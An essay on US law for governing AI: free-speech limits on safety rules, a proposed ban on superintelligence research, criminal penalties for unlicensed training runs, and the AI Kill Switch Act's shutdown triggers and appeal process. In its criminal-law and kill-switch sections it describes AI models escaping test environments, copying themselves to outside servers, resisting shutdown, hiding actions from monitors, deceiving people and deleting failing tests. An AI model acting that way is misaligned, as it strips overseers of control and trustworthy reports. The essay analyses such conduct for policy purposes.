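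Whether a safety requirement restrains speech depends on what it covers. Testing whether a model can escape from a sealed environment has little to do with the ideas the model expresses. A rule requiring the model to refuse to explain how to make a dangerous virus directly regulates content, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. The state could still win, since preventing a pandemic is a compelling interest, but it would have to limit the rule to information that gave real help to an attacker, and a ban on discussing virology would be far too broad.

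Even a narrow rule may change what a model says about other subjects. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it became malicious in conversations unrelated to programming. A developer who retrains a model to satisfy a regulator may cause side effects that neither wanted. A sensible regulator would tell the developer which danger to remove and let the developer choose the method.

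### Offering a service

A shutdown order usually stops a company from offering a service, and the state can often regulate even a business that sells speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials sought to close an adult bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar the closure, since prostitution has nothing to do with selling books. By analogy, the state could order a company to stop running a model that kept breaking into computers, even if millions of people also used it to write letters.

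*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) was about a whole communications service. Congress had required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, mainly because China might obtain data about Americans. The decision helps a government that wants to shut down an AI service for reasons unrelated to what it says. Even Barthold, who defends broad protection for AI, accepts that the state may regulate an AI company's cybersecurity and data practices.

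The First Amendment still limits the government when it calls its target a service. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017) the Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media altogether, although the state had good reason to protect children. If a company can block one dangerous function, an order to switch off the entire model burdens much more speech than necessary. The reason for the order also matters. A company can claim, as Anthropic has, that officials are punishing it for criticising them, and it does not have to prove that its model is speech to make that claim.

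A state might try to avoid these problems by requiring developers to publish information instead of seeking permission. This is not a prior restraint, but the First Amendment also limits the state's power to compel speech. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law but warned that xAI might eventually win. Sokhansanj and Arnold think such laws are legally safer when they require facts about a product rather than opinions on a disputed subject. A developer might therefore find it harder to challenge a requirement to publish its test results than a requirement to publish an estimate of the risk of human extinction.

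### A proposed ban on publishing AI research

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would restrict speech far more directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that countries ban research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would forbid anyone to assist or share this research, including by teaching or publishing it. Each country would penalise researchers who broke the rules, and an international body could revise the list of banned topics.

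The ban is meant to protect the draft's limit on training runs, which forbids any above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Better training methods would steadily weaken that limit. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limit effective.

A court applying Stewart's test would be very unlikely to grant an injunction against a typical paper. Publishing a method that made training 20 per cent cheaper would cause no direct or immediate damage, because other people would first have to adopt it, combine it with further advances, and build a dangerous model. The danger comes from many papers together, like the danger from Rabinowitz's factories, but a judge would have only one paper to consider. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concluded in 2025 that such an injunction would need hard evidence, and that nobody had yet shown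 that AI could cause destruction. The break-ins of 2026 have weakened the second point, but they are evidence about particular models and do not show that a particular paper would lead to a catastrophe.

Instead of seeking an injunction, the government could prosecute researchers after they publish, which is closer to what the draft proposes. That would avoid the special rule against prior restraint, but a judge would still apply strict scrutiny because the law would single out papers by their content. Jeffries's argument is most persuasive here, because an injunction would stop one paper, while the threat of prison for research that "materially" advances AI could keep hundreds of cautious people from publishing anything that might qualify.

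That line would be hard to draw. For example, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was mainly about machine translation, and the draft permits research on specific applications if it doesn't advance general abilities. Yet Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for training by a factor of about seven, roughly two years' progress. A court might well find the ban too vague for researchers to follow, or find that it suppressed far more useful work than necessary.

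If the law required researchers to submit papers for review before publication, the *Freedman* safeguards would probably apply too. The draft's articles on research set no deadline for review and give researchers no right to go to court, so Congress would have to add both. Signing a treaty would not change this, because international agreements cannot override the Constitution.

Supporters of the ban can point to the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that its constitutionality is unresolved. Supporters can also answer the objection that silencing *The Progressive* achieved nothing, because a treaty that covered nearly every country would leave fewer places where someone else could publish. But the treaty would not prevent independent discovery, and discovering better training methods may require much less equipment than building a hydrogen bomb.

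The government has legally safer ways to slow research. It can decline to fund it, and it can require its employees and contractors to agree to submit their writing for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer. The government can also restrict large training runs, which are conduct, and leave people free to write about them. Scher and colleagues would reply that this only postpones the danger, because the state would have to lower its limit on training repeatedly until it covered people who owned only a few chips.

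## Deciding whether building without permission should be a crime

A state that limits or licenses training runs has to decide what to do about a company that starts one without permission. It could fine the company or cancel its other licences. It could also make the unauthorised run a crime and send the people responsible to prison, as Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026.

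The proposal relies on precautionary offences, which criminalise conduct that might lead to harm, whether or not harm follows. In most American states, for example, someone who drives with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent commits an offence even if the road is empty and he drives perfectly. The prosecutor has to prove the alcohol level and the driving, but not that anyone was in danger, and the driver cannot defend himself by showing that he tolerates alcohol well. Similarly, a company on trial for training a model without a licence could not defend itself by showing that the model was harmless.

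Making it a crime to build without permission would spare prosecutors from having to argue that a model is dangerous. They might lose that argument, since current tests often cannot establish whether a model is dangerous. But it would also mean that nobody has to prove the danger beyond reasonable doubt. The legislature would decide in advance that the whole class of conduct is too dangerous, and the court would decide only whether the defendant engaged in it.

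### Attempts, possession, endangerment and unlicensed acts

Not every crime that comes before harm is precautionary in this sense.

| Offence | What the prosecutor has to prove | An example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | The defendant intended a particular crime and went beyond preparing for it | An engineer starts training a model in order to attack a power grid |
| Endangerment | The defendant put other people at risk, usually recklessly | A laboratory gives internet access to a model that has already escaped once, without fixing the weakness |
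| Possession | The defendant knowingly had a forbidden thing | A company keeps a copy of a forbidden model |
| Breach of a licence | The defendant did something without the required licence, or broke its terms | A company starts a very large training run without applying |

Punishing attempts is the easiest to justify, because the engineer has already chosen to do harm. In an endangerment case, the jury has to hear evidence about the risk the laboratory created. Possession and licence offences require neither a harmful purpose nor a danger in the particular case, so a defendant can be guilty of them without having wronged anyone in the way the man with the revolver did.

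Long sentences for building without a licence can therefore punish harmless conduct more severely than dangerous conduct. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, treats recklessly endangering someone's life as a misdemeanour, which normally means at most a year in jail. If an unlicensed training run carried a 20-year sentence, a developer could face it without having put anyone at risk.

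### Answering for what someone else might do

In *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), the legal philosophers A. P. Simester and Andrew von Hirsch accept that preventing harm is a good reason for a law, but do not think this is enough to justify punishing a person whose conduct leads to harm only if something else happens. The state must also show that it is fair to hold that person responsible for the eventual harm. They call this the problem of fair imputation.

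Punishing someone for making a harm possible is hardest to justify when the harm depends on another person's free choice. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife makes a stabbing possible, but the customer chooses to commit it. Simester and von Hirsch hold that the shopkeeper is answerable if he involves himself in that choice, for instance by encouraging the attack or by selling the knife in order to help with it. If the state punished him without such involvement, it would be punishing him because other people cannot be trusted.

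By this standard, a developer who sells a general-purpose model is not automatically responsible when a stranger uses it to write a virus, but a developer who advertises the model to criminals is. Much of the recent concern about AI is about models that break into computers or evade shutdown on their own. If no person makes a wrongful choice between the training and the damage, it is much easier to hold the developer responsible. As under Nozick's theory, the case for holding the developer responsible is weaker while the model is still in training.

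Simester and von Hirsch also consider harms that come from many small contributions, such as pollution. One factory's waste may be harmless, but its owner still has a duty to do a fair share in keeping the river clean. This reasoning could justify making each developer obey a cap on total risk like the one Rabinowitz proposed, but not punishing one developer as if it had caused the whole danger.

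### Husak and Duff on crimes of disobedience

Douglas Husak, who thinks the United States has far too many crimes, sets four conditions for offences of risk prevention in *Overcriminalization* (2008). The risk must be substantial, and the prohibition must reduce it. The state must also be entitled to punish someone who causes the feared harm directly and on purpose. The defendant must be culpable with regard to that harm, and intending to do the forbidden act is not enough.

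The third condition is easily met here, since any state may punish mass killing, but the fourth is demanding. Suppose an engineer knows that a training run has no licence but reasonably believes, from the tests, that the model could not hurt anyone. She has knowingly broken the law, but she is not reckless about a catastrophe, so Husak's fourth condition would rule out punishing her for risking one. Applied strictly, it would also rule out punishing many people who drive slightly over the alcohol limit and believe they are safe, which is probably too generous.

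In *Answering for Crime* (2007), Antony Duff gives a reason to punish people who break a regulation without harming anyone. He agrees that a state must not punish blameless conduct, but argues that breaking a sensible regulation can itself be wrong. An experienced driver may be right that she could drive safely after several drinks, but other road users cannot check this, and drivers judge their own abilities poorly, particularly after drinking. By making an exception for herself, she refuses other road users an assurance that everyone else has to give. Duff regards this as a kind of arrogance towards fellow citizens.

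Duff's argument applies well to a company that trains a model secretly because its engineers are confident that it is safe. They may be right, but the public has no way to know, and the company has avoided the burden of reassuring the public that its competitors took on when they applied for a licence. The argument depends on the regulation being justified, so it does not support a licensing rule that no careful developer could satisfy. Such arrogance is also a fairly modest wrong if the model really was safe, so it can justify a conviction and a fine much more easily than 20 years in prison.

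### Alexander's doomsday machine

Larry Alexander, who later wrote *Danger* with Ferzan, denies that the penalty for a modest wrong must always be modest. In *The Doomsday Machine* (1980), he separates retribution, which gives wrongdoers what they deserve, from prevention, which he thinks is more like locking a door.

In one of Alexander's examples, a burglar telephones a householder to say he is coming that night. The burglar has a weak heart and might die if he has to search for the valuables, so he asks the householder to leave them in plain sight. The householder hides them on the top shelf of a closet and comes home to find the burglar dead. Few people would say that the householder had punished the burglar excessively. Alexander also thinks a castle owner need not drain his moat when a thief who cannot swim has promised to cross it.

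Alexander then imagines a satellite, known to everyone, that detects every crime and instantly destroys anyone who commits one knowingly and without an excuse, even if the crime is deliberate overparking. He sees no relevant reason why a society may not use the satellite if the householder may hide his valuables. He thinks the same holds even if the satellite catches only one offender in three or strikes a year after the crime. If the satellite is acceptable, then perhaps judges who impose harsh sentences that everyone knew about beforehand are acceptable too.

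On this account, a preventive penalty requires only that the offender had no right to do the act and had adequate notice of the penalty. The penalty need not be proportionate to the offence, or the mildest that would work. Alexander accepts that a sheriff with 500 sunbathers on the courthouse lawn could set up an automatic machine gun, give them five minutes' warning and leave. If he is right, Congress could impose 20 years in prison for an unlicensed training run, as long as it announced the penalty clearly and nobody had a right to carry out the run.

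Most readers will think the machine gun shows that the argument has gone wrong. The householder only makes his property harder to steal, while a judge decides to hurt someone after the crime is over. Alexander considers a closer comparison, in which a castle owner comes home to find crocodiles attacking a trespasser in the moat and could call them off with a whistle. He remarks that requiring the owner to whistle would give people a great incentive to build machines that nobody can stop. But surely the owner does have to whistle, and a sentencing judge can likewise always withhold the punishment. Alexander could answer that nobody would fear a judge who always did so, but that is a reason to impose some penalty, not an enormous one.

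Von Hirsch, defending proportionality, adds that a sentence expresses blame, and that a court that blames someone more than he deserves treats him unjustly even if he was warned. A practical objection is that a company facing the same penalty for slightly exceeding a limit as for building something extremely dangerous has little reason to stop once it has exceeded the limit.

Even someone who accepts Alexander's argument should hesitate to use it here. In his imaginary society, the only crimes are clear violations of other people's moral rights, and the satellite is never wrong about what the offender knew. A precautionary offence covers conduct that may have violated nobody's rights, and juries make mistakes. Alexander himself is uneasy about punishing people who sincerely but wrongly believe they are entitled to act. Adequate notice also requires a rule clear enough for people to tell in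 advance whether they would be breaking it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 but had not yet released the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. They introduced it on 23 September, and the text is now public as Senate bill 5493.

The threshold for superintelligence rose between the announcement and the later text. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued with the announcement, included any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the later text as covering a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that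 can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The ban on such systems would be permanent. The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold that Belfield described as standard in 2024. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

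Individuals who broke the law could "in some cases" go to prison for up to 20 years (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). The September summary also included a "corporate death penalty" (forced dissolution) for companies, and extended the penalties to anyone who attempted to violate or circumvent the rules.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, compares the bill's 20-year penalty with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act sets a minimum of 25 years for making or possessing a nuclear weapon without authority, but a maximum of ten for wilfully running a reactor without a licence, unless the offender means to harm the United States or help a foreign country. Everyone who builds an atomic bomb knows what it is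 for, but a general-purpose model that might turn out to be dangerous is more like the reactor. The comparison therefore supports a lower maximum for most offenders.

The sponsors' main justification is that AI companies are losing control of their systems. They also point out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each promised to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous to handle safely. A company that made such a promise cannot easily argue that no one could tell when to stop. But the promises depended on whether a company's safeguards could handle the danger, while the ban on superintelligence would apply however good the safeguards were.

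During the pause, nobody could get a charter, so the bill would temporarily forbid the activity itself rather than only punish building without permission. A developer could do nothing to end the restriction. Its length would depend on how quickly the government hired staff, and an administration that disliked either AI or the new department could leave posts empty for years. Duff's argument would become weaker the longer this went on. The pause should have a fixed end date that only Congress could extend.

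Husak's second condition is that the prohibition must actually reduce the risk. A permanent ban in one country might fail to do so if the work moves to another. Roll Call reports that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement, though the bill does tell the government to seek one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised AI companies, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, even one that lasts for years, but opposes a permanent and unilateral ban in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026).

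### Whether an engineer could know

The threshold for the pause is easy to apply because an engineer can calculate, before a run begins, the date it would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> a second together, and would reach the threshold after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

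Nobody can tell from the definition of superintelligence whether a model has to beat an average adult or the best specialist in each field. Whether a model qualifies may also depend on how testers divide up human abilities. Suppose they use 100 tasks, of which 60 are in mathematics and ten each are in law, medicine, engineering and writing. A model that beats people at all the mathematics tasks and nothing else wins at most of the tasks but in only one of the five domains. A definition that refers to "domains or tasks" could include this model, although it is not what the sponsors fear.

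The earlier wording, in the September summary, would have created a more immediate problem because it drew the line at matching human performance. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that equals human reasoning. If he was right, a model already on the market may have crossed that line. The introduced text avoids some of this difficulty by requiring that a model exceed human performance, but engineers would still need a way to measure whether it does.

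The second half of the definition is clearer in principle but nearly impossible to test. A laboratory cannot safely let a model try to disempower humanity, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that a model could do something it had never done. Prosecutors would probably rely instead on the bill's separate list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics".

Del Schlangen quotes these provisions in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. They include the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, to circumvent restrictions in order to hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess,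 fund or deploy, internally or for customers, a system that displayed any of them.

Schlangen objects that this would ban AI that companies already use, because the sponsors say that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. The objection seems right. Existing models can deceive people, and if that is enough for a ban, anyone who keeps a capable open model on a laptop might possess a forbidden system. Supporters could say that they want to stop today's most dangerous models too, but then Congress should debate that ban openly, under a name that does not suggest something more distant. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, so he may not intend the bill to be read so broadly.

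Some of the bill's words also leave much for a jury to interpret. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Engineers might disagree about whether this is a great acceleration. Casar has since suggested a narrower law against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. That law would need to define the term, which the present bill uses once without a definition.

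American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give fair warning. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine how someone would ordinarily commit the crime and then guess how risky that was. The Court did not doubt the constitutionality of most laws that require a jury to assess the risk of what a defendant actually did. A ban on AI that "could lead to" superintelligence is closer to the clause the Court rejected, since a jury would have to imagine what future engineers might make of a model. A list of measurable abilities, each with a published test and a passing score, would be much safer from a vagueness challenge.

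### A deliberate violation and an unexpected one

Suppose a company's managers knowingly ignore the ban. They divide a huge training run among several data centres under different company names. Halfway through, their tests show that the model can do most of the work of AI research and has tried to copy itself to an outside server. They delete the results and continue.

Nearly all the theories support prosecution here, even if officials find the model before it does any damage. The managers had notice, and they hid their work because they knew it was unlawful. They also knew why the law forbade such systems and saw the danger appear in their own tests, so they meet Husak's condition of culpability regarding the harm itself. Since the model might act without any outsider's help, it is fair to hold them answerable for what it might do. A long sentence could be proportionate for a manager who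 thought there was a real chance of mass death and went ahead for profit, but not for a technician who kept the servers running and was told only that the customer wanted privacy.

Suppose a researcher has a charter to train a model for designing medicines. She stays within its terms, but when she tests the finished model, she finds that it is very good at designing chemical weapons. Her conduct is the same as it was the day before, yet she now knows that she possesses a system with a forbidden characteristic.

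A Supreme Court case about a rifle supports leniency toward some developers who build without permission. Harold Staples owned an AR-15, which is normally semi-automatic, but parts of his had been altered so that it could fire automatically. That made it a machine gun, and possessing an unregistered machine gun carried up to ten years in prison. Staples said the rifle had never fired automatically while he owned it. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that made it a machine gun, partly because the penalty was severe.

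The Court was interpreting a law that did not mention knowledge, and Congress can choose a different standard. According to Reason, the Sanders–Casar bill would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk in a way that departs greatly from how a law-abiding person would behave. A careful researcher with an approved plan should not count as reckless. But every competent researcher knows that models often develop abilities their makers did not expect. A prosecutor could present that knowledge as awareness of the risk, which would make the researcher who had thought hardest about the dangers the easiest to convict.

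It is harder to decide what the law should require after a developer discovers that her model has dangerous capabilities. If possession is a crime from the moment she sees the test results, she cannot lawfully keep the model long enough to report it, and she may be tempted to destroy the evidence or avoid such tests in future. The sponsors' summary gives the new agency the job of supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, which makes sense only if someone may hold the model during that work. The law should explicitly allow this. It could, for example, give her three days to report the discovery, require her to keep the model offline in the meantime, and make it a crime only to hide the result or keep using the model.

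The three days should start when the developer learns of the ability, because developers can be slow to notice what their systems do. The sponsors complain that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out of their restrictions. A company that takes that long because of poor monitoring may deserve a penalty for it, but it has not knowingly kept a dangerous system.

### Prison, fines and the loss of a licence

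A fine is the natural penalty for a company that files a report late or slightly exceeds its authorised computation. It works less well against a deliberate violation that might be profitable. If a company expects to make $10 billion from a secret run and has a one-in-two chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $20 billion to make the run unprofitable on average. A start-up with $5 billion cannot pay that much, and shareholders bear most of the cost of a fine even when they knew nothing about the violation.

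Taking away a company's licence protects the public more directly than prosecuting the company. A regulator can do it without proving a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and can restore the licence when the company has fixed the problem. This suits a careless company much better than a criminal trial. But a regulator cannot take a licence from a company that never applied for one, so a licensing system probably also needs to make building without a licence a crime, just as driving tests need a penalty for people who drive without passing.

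Dissolving a company is far more drastic and may be impossible to undo. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice over its destruction of documents about its client Enron. The firm, which had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, gave up its licences to audit public companies and collapsed. Three years later the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. Dissolving an AI company also does not remove a dangerous model, which creditors may regard as the company's most valuable asset. The court would need a separate order to secure or destroy the model, and it could often issue that order without dissolving the company.

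An executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, so if anything would deter managers from hiding a training run, prison would. But because the punishment is personal, it can also frighten honest people out of useful work, particularly those whose job is to look for dangerous abilities in AI systems. A legislature could limit this effect by reserving prison for people who knowingly trained a forbidden system, concealed one or kept using one after discovering what it could do, and by using fines and licence conditions for lesser breaches. Disobeying a shutdown order could carry its own civil penalties.

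Raising the maximum sentence may add little deterrence. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review of deterrence research that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. Inspectors could find large training runs, as Barnett argues. Money spent on inspection would also stop runs by people whom no sentence would deter.

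## Writing a shutdown power that can be challenged

Inspectors can find a secret training run, but a lawfully released model may start to misbehave only after thousands of businesses rely on it. An official then needs the power to stop the model within hours, and its developer needs a fair chance to prove the official wrong. The Commerce Department used export-control law to act against two Anthropic models in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it.

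The next month, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require the largest AI companies to keep a working way to slow or stop their models, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The bill covers models developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million, and companies that sell access to such a model and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary would have to update these definitions every year, so officials could widen or narrow the law's coverage without going back to Congress.

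### What has to happen first

A legislature can let officials act on a credible risk or make them wait until damage has occurred. A trigger based on risk may prevent the first disaster, but if it is too loose, officials will issue orders after an alarming news story or a tip from a competitor. A judge can more easily check whether damage has occurred, but if the law defines damage too narrowly, officials will have to let a dangerous model keep running or pretend that the definition has been met.

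The AI Kill Switch Act seems to take the second course, because the Secretary must find that a "covered incident" has occurred. But there are four kinds of covered incident:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down.
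- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires damage. If a model that manages hospital bookings deleted part of its own activity log, the Secretary could order a shutdown even if no patient had missed an appointment. The order would be preventive restraint because, although the finding is about a past event, the Secretary would be acting to prevent a worse one.

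It makes sense to put the trigger there because the deleted log is evidence about this particular model, and a judge can examine it without relying on anyone's forecast. Like a failed test, the log could justify a short suspension but not a year offline.

The definition of loss of control is too broad. If a programmer asks a model to fix a bug and the model deletes the failing test instead, it has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended. The bill gives examples, such as disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting or gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights, but does not limit the definition to them. A Secretary who looked hard enough could probably find a covered incident in any popular model, so the trigger would protect nobody. Congress could limit the definition to the listed examples or require a real prospect of serious harm.

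In other respects the trigger is too narrow. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors present the bill as a response to two events, the break-in at Hugging Face and the discovery of how well Anthropic's models could hack. Neither clearly qualifies as a covered incident. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the government acted against Anthropic after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. A model that follows a stranger's instructions to write malicious code has not resisted shutdown or hidden anything, so it is hard to call the episode a covered incident until the code does enormous damage.

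The break-in raises a different problem, because the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside an OpenAI test and involved a model the company had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and government lawyers could argue that a model has left that environment when it is breaking into another company's computers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that the test was still running.

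The bill needs some exclusion for tests, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and companies would test less if every alarming result could bring a shutdown order. It could exclude what a model does inside the test environment but still cover anything it does to outsiders.

### Who decides, and how much they may switch off

Under the bill, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement, and all three serve the same president. A minister can act quickly and read secret intelligence, and has to answer to the public for a bad decision. But a minister may also use the power against a company that has criticised the government. One sign of this would be shutdown orders against critics' models while equally dangerous models from friendlier companies keep running.

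Requiring a judge's approval would make such abuse harder. In England, health officials who want to detain an infectious person must ask a justice of the peace, and the order can last at most 28 days at a time. Judges elsewhere approve urgent search warrants by telephone, so approval need not take long. But most judges know little about AI, and one who hears only the official's side in the middle of the night will nearly always agree. It may be better to let the official order a shutdown alone and require a judge's approval to continue it after three days.

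The official also needs a choice of measures. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes interventions as narrow as disconnecting one chip and as broad as disconnecting a data centre. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company may only need to block the criminal's access. An agent that has escaped without the company's knowledge may require several broader measures at once. The guide advises officials to ask which measure would stop the incident with the least disruption, and who controls it. A cloud provider or network operator may control that measure, but the bill's emergency orders go only to the company whose model caused the incident.

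The bill gives the Secretary a reasonable range of options. An order could make a company stop the model from running, end everyone's access or suspend particular users. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This limits the Secretary, but it doesn't take into account the harm the order itself would do. The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure only when writing the general rules on what shutdown equipment companies must have. The Secretary should also have to consider that risk before issuing each order.

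The power to suspend particular users has received too little attention. After a covered incident, the Secretary could direct a company to cut off anyone the Secretary had identified as likely to break the law or even the company's terms of service. Under the bill, only the company could then petition for reconsideration or review. A journalist who lost access would have to either rely on the company to object or find another legal ground for suing.

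A well-drafted order also has to work in practice. The German broadcaster DW observes that the bill would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity quickly enough. Officials might not know where the model was running, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres going after the grid connection failed. The paper criticises current proposals for concentrating on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. The AI Kill Switch Act is less open to this criticism than most, because it requires companies to maintain the switch and lets officials audit whether they used it, but it does not require anyone to practise a shutdown.

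### Acting first and hearing the developer afterwards

A court normally hears both sides before the state takes something valuable. Campaigners for shutdown powers say an emergency involving AI may not leave enough time for a hearing. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* describes a scenario in which a regulator receives evidence of an imminent emergency and has to stop several companies' systems at once. Even a company that noticed a serious fault in a competitor's model might need days to reach the right people and persuade them to act.

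Suppose an escaped agent is doing $50 million of damage an hour and a hearing would take two days (all figures here are invented). If the official has identified the right model, waiting for the hearing would cost $2.4 billion. If a two-day shutdown costs the developer $60 million whether or not the official is right, shutting the model down before the hearing is worthwhile as long as the chance that the official is right exceeds 2.5 per cent. If the shutdown also costs the model's users $600 million, the threshold rises to 27.5 per cent. An official who ignores the users' losses may therefore act on far too little evidence, even in an emergency.

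American law has long allowed officials to act before holding a hearing when public health is at stake. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that city inspectors did not have to give the owner a hearing before destroying 47 barrels of poultry that they thought had gone bad. The owner could sue them afterwards and recover damages if the poultry had been fit to eat. Federal quarantine rules offer more protection, since officials can detain someone immediately but must reassess the order within 72 hours, even if the detained person does not ask them to.

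Food recalls offer a closer model for AI. If there is a reasonable probability that a food will cause serious illness or death, the Food and Drug Administration first gives the company a chance to recall it voluntarily. If the company refuses, the agency can order it to stop distributing the food immediately, and must then offer the company a hearing within two days. The agency can order a recall only after offering that hearing. An AI developer could likewise have an hour or two to contain the problem itself, unless the delay would be dangerous. Companies that cooperated would avoid an order, and officials would quickly learn which companies were not cooperating.

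These precedents support a short period of restraint without a hearing, but not a long one. An inspector can smell that poultry is rotten, while engineers may disagree for weeks about why a model concealed something. The warehouse's customers could buy chicken elsewhere, but a company that has built its software around one model can't always switch to another. The poultry owner could also recover damages from the city, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act provides no compensation for a mistaken order. Nozick would object to the lack of compensation even if the official had acted reasonably.

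### From the order to a court

Suppose the Secretary issues an order at noon on a Monday.

| Time after the order | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| As soon as practicable | The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and activity records, and notifies users |
| 48 hours | The company's last chance to ask the Secretary to reconsider; the order stays in force meanwhile |
| 7 days at the latest | The Secretary's answer is due, five days after the request; silence counts as refusal |
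| 60 days | The company's last chance to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| After that | No deadline for the court's ruling and no date on which the order expires |

A model that brings in $500 million a year, the minimum the bill covers, earns about $1.4 million a day. If it were shut down, its developer would lose about $10 million in revenue by the end of the first week and $82 million by the sixtieth day.

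The company does not have to wait 60 days. It could petition the court on the first day and ask the judges to suspend the order while they consider the case. But courts often treat a decision as unfinished while an agency is reconsidering it, so a company that asked the Secretary to reconsider might have to wait for the answer before going to court. The company should not have to choose between the two, and one sentence in the bill could let it pursue both at once.

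Treating silence as refusal helps the developer because an official cannot keep the case out of court by never answering. But it leaves the judges with no explanation to review. A rule based on the *Freedman* safeguards would work better. If the Secretary missed the deadline, the case would go to a judge automatically, while the model stayed offline for a few more days.

Aviation law uses the same three periods as the bill but protects the company much better. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspends a pilot's or an airline's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask for a review of whether there is an emergency. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, must answer within five days and can suspend the order. It must decide the whole appeal within 60 days. In the AI bill, the official who issued the order also reviews it, and the 60-day limit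 applies to the company's filing rather than to the decision.

The most serious fault in the timetable is that the order has no expiry date. Because the Secretary only has to find that an incident *has occurred*, the basis for the order never goes away. Even if a company repaired its model completely, it would still be true that the model had once evaded a monitor. The bill gives the company no right to reapply after a repair, although the company could keep asking informally.

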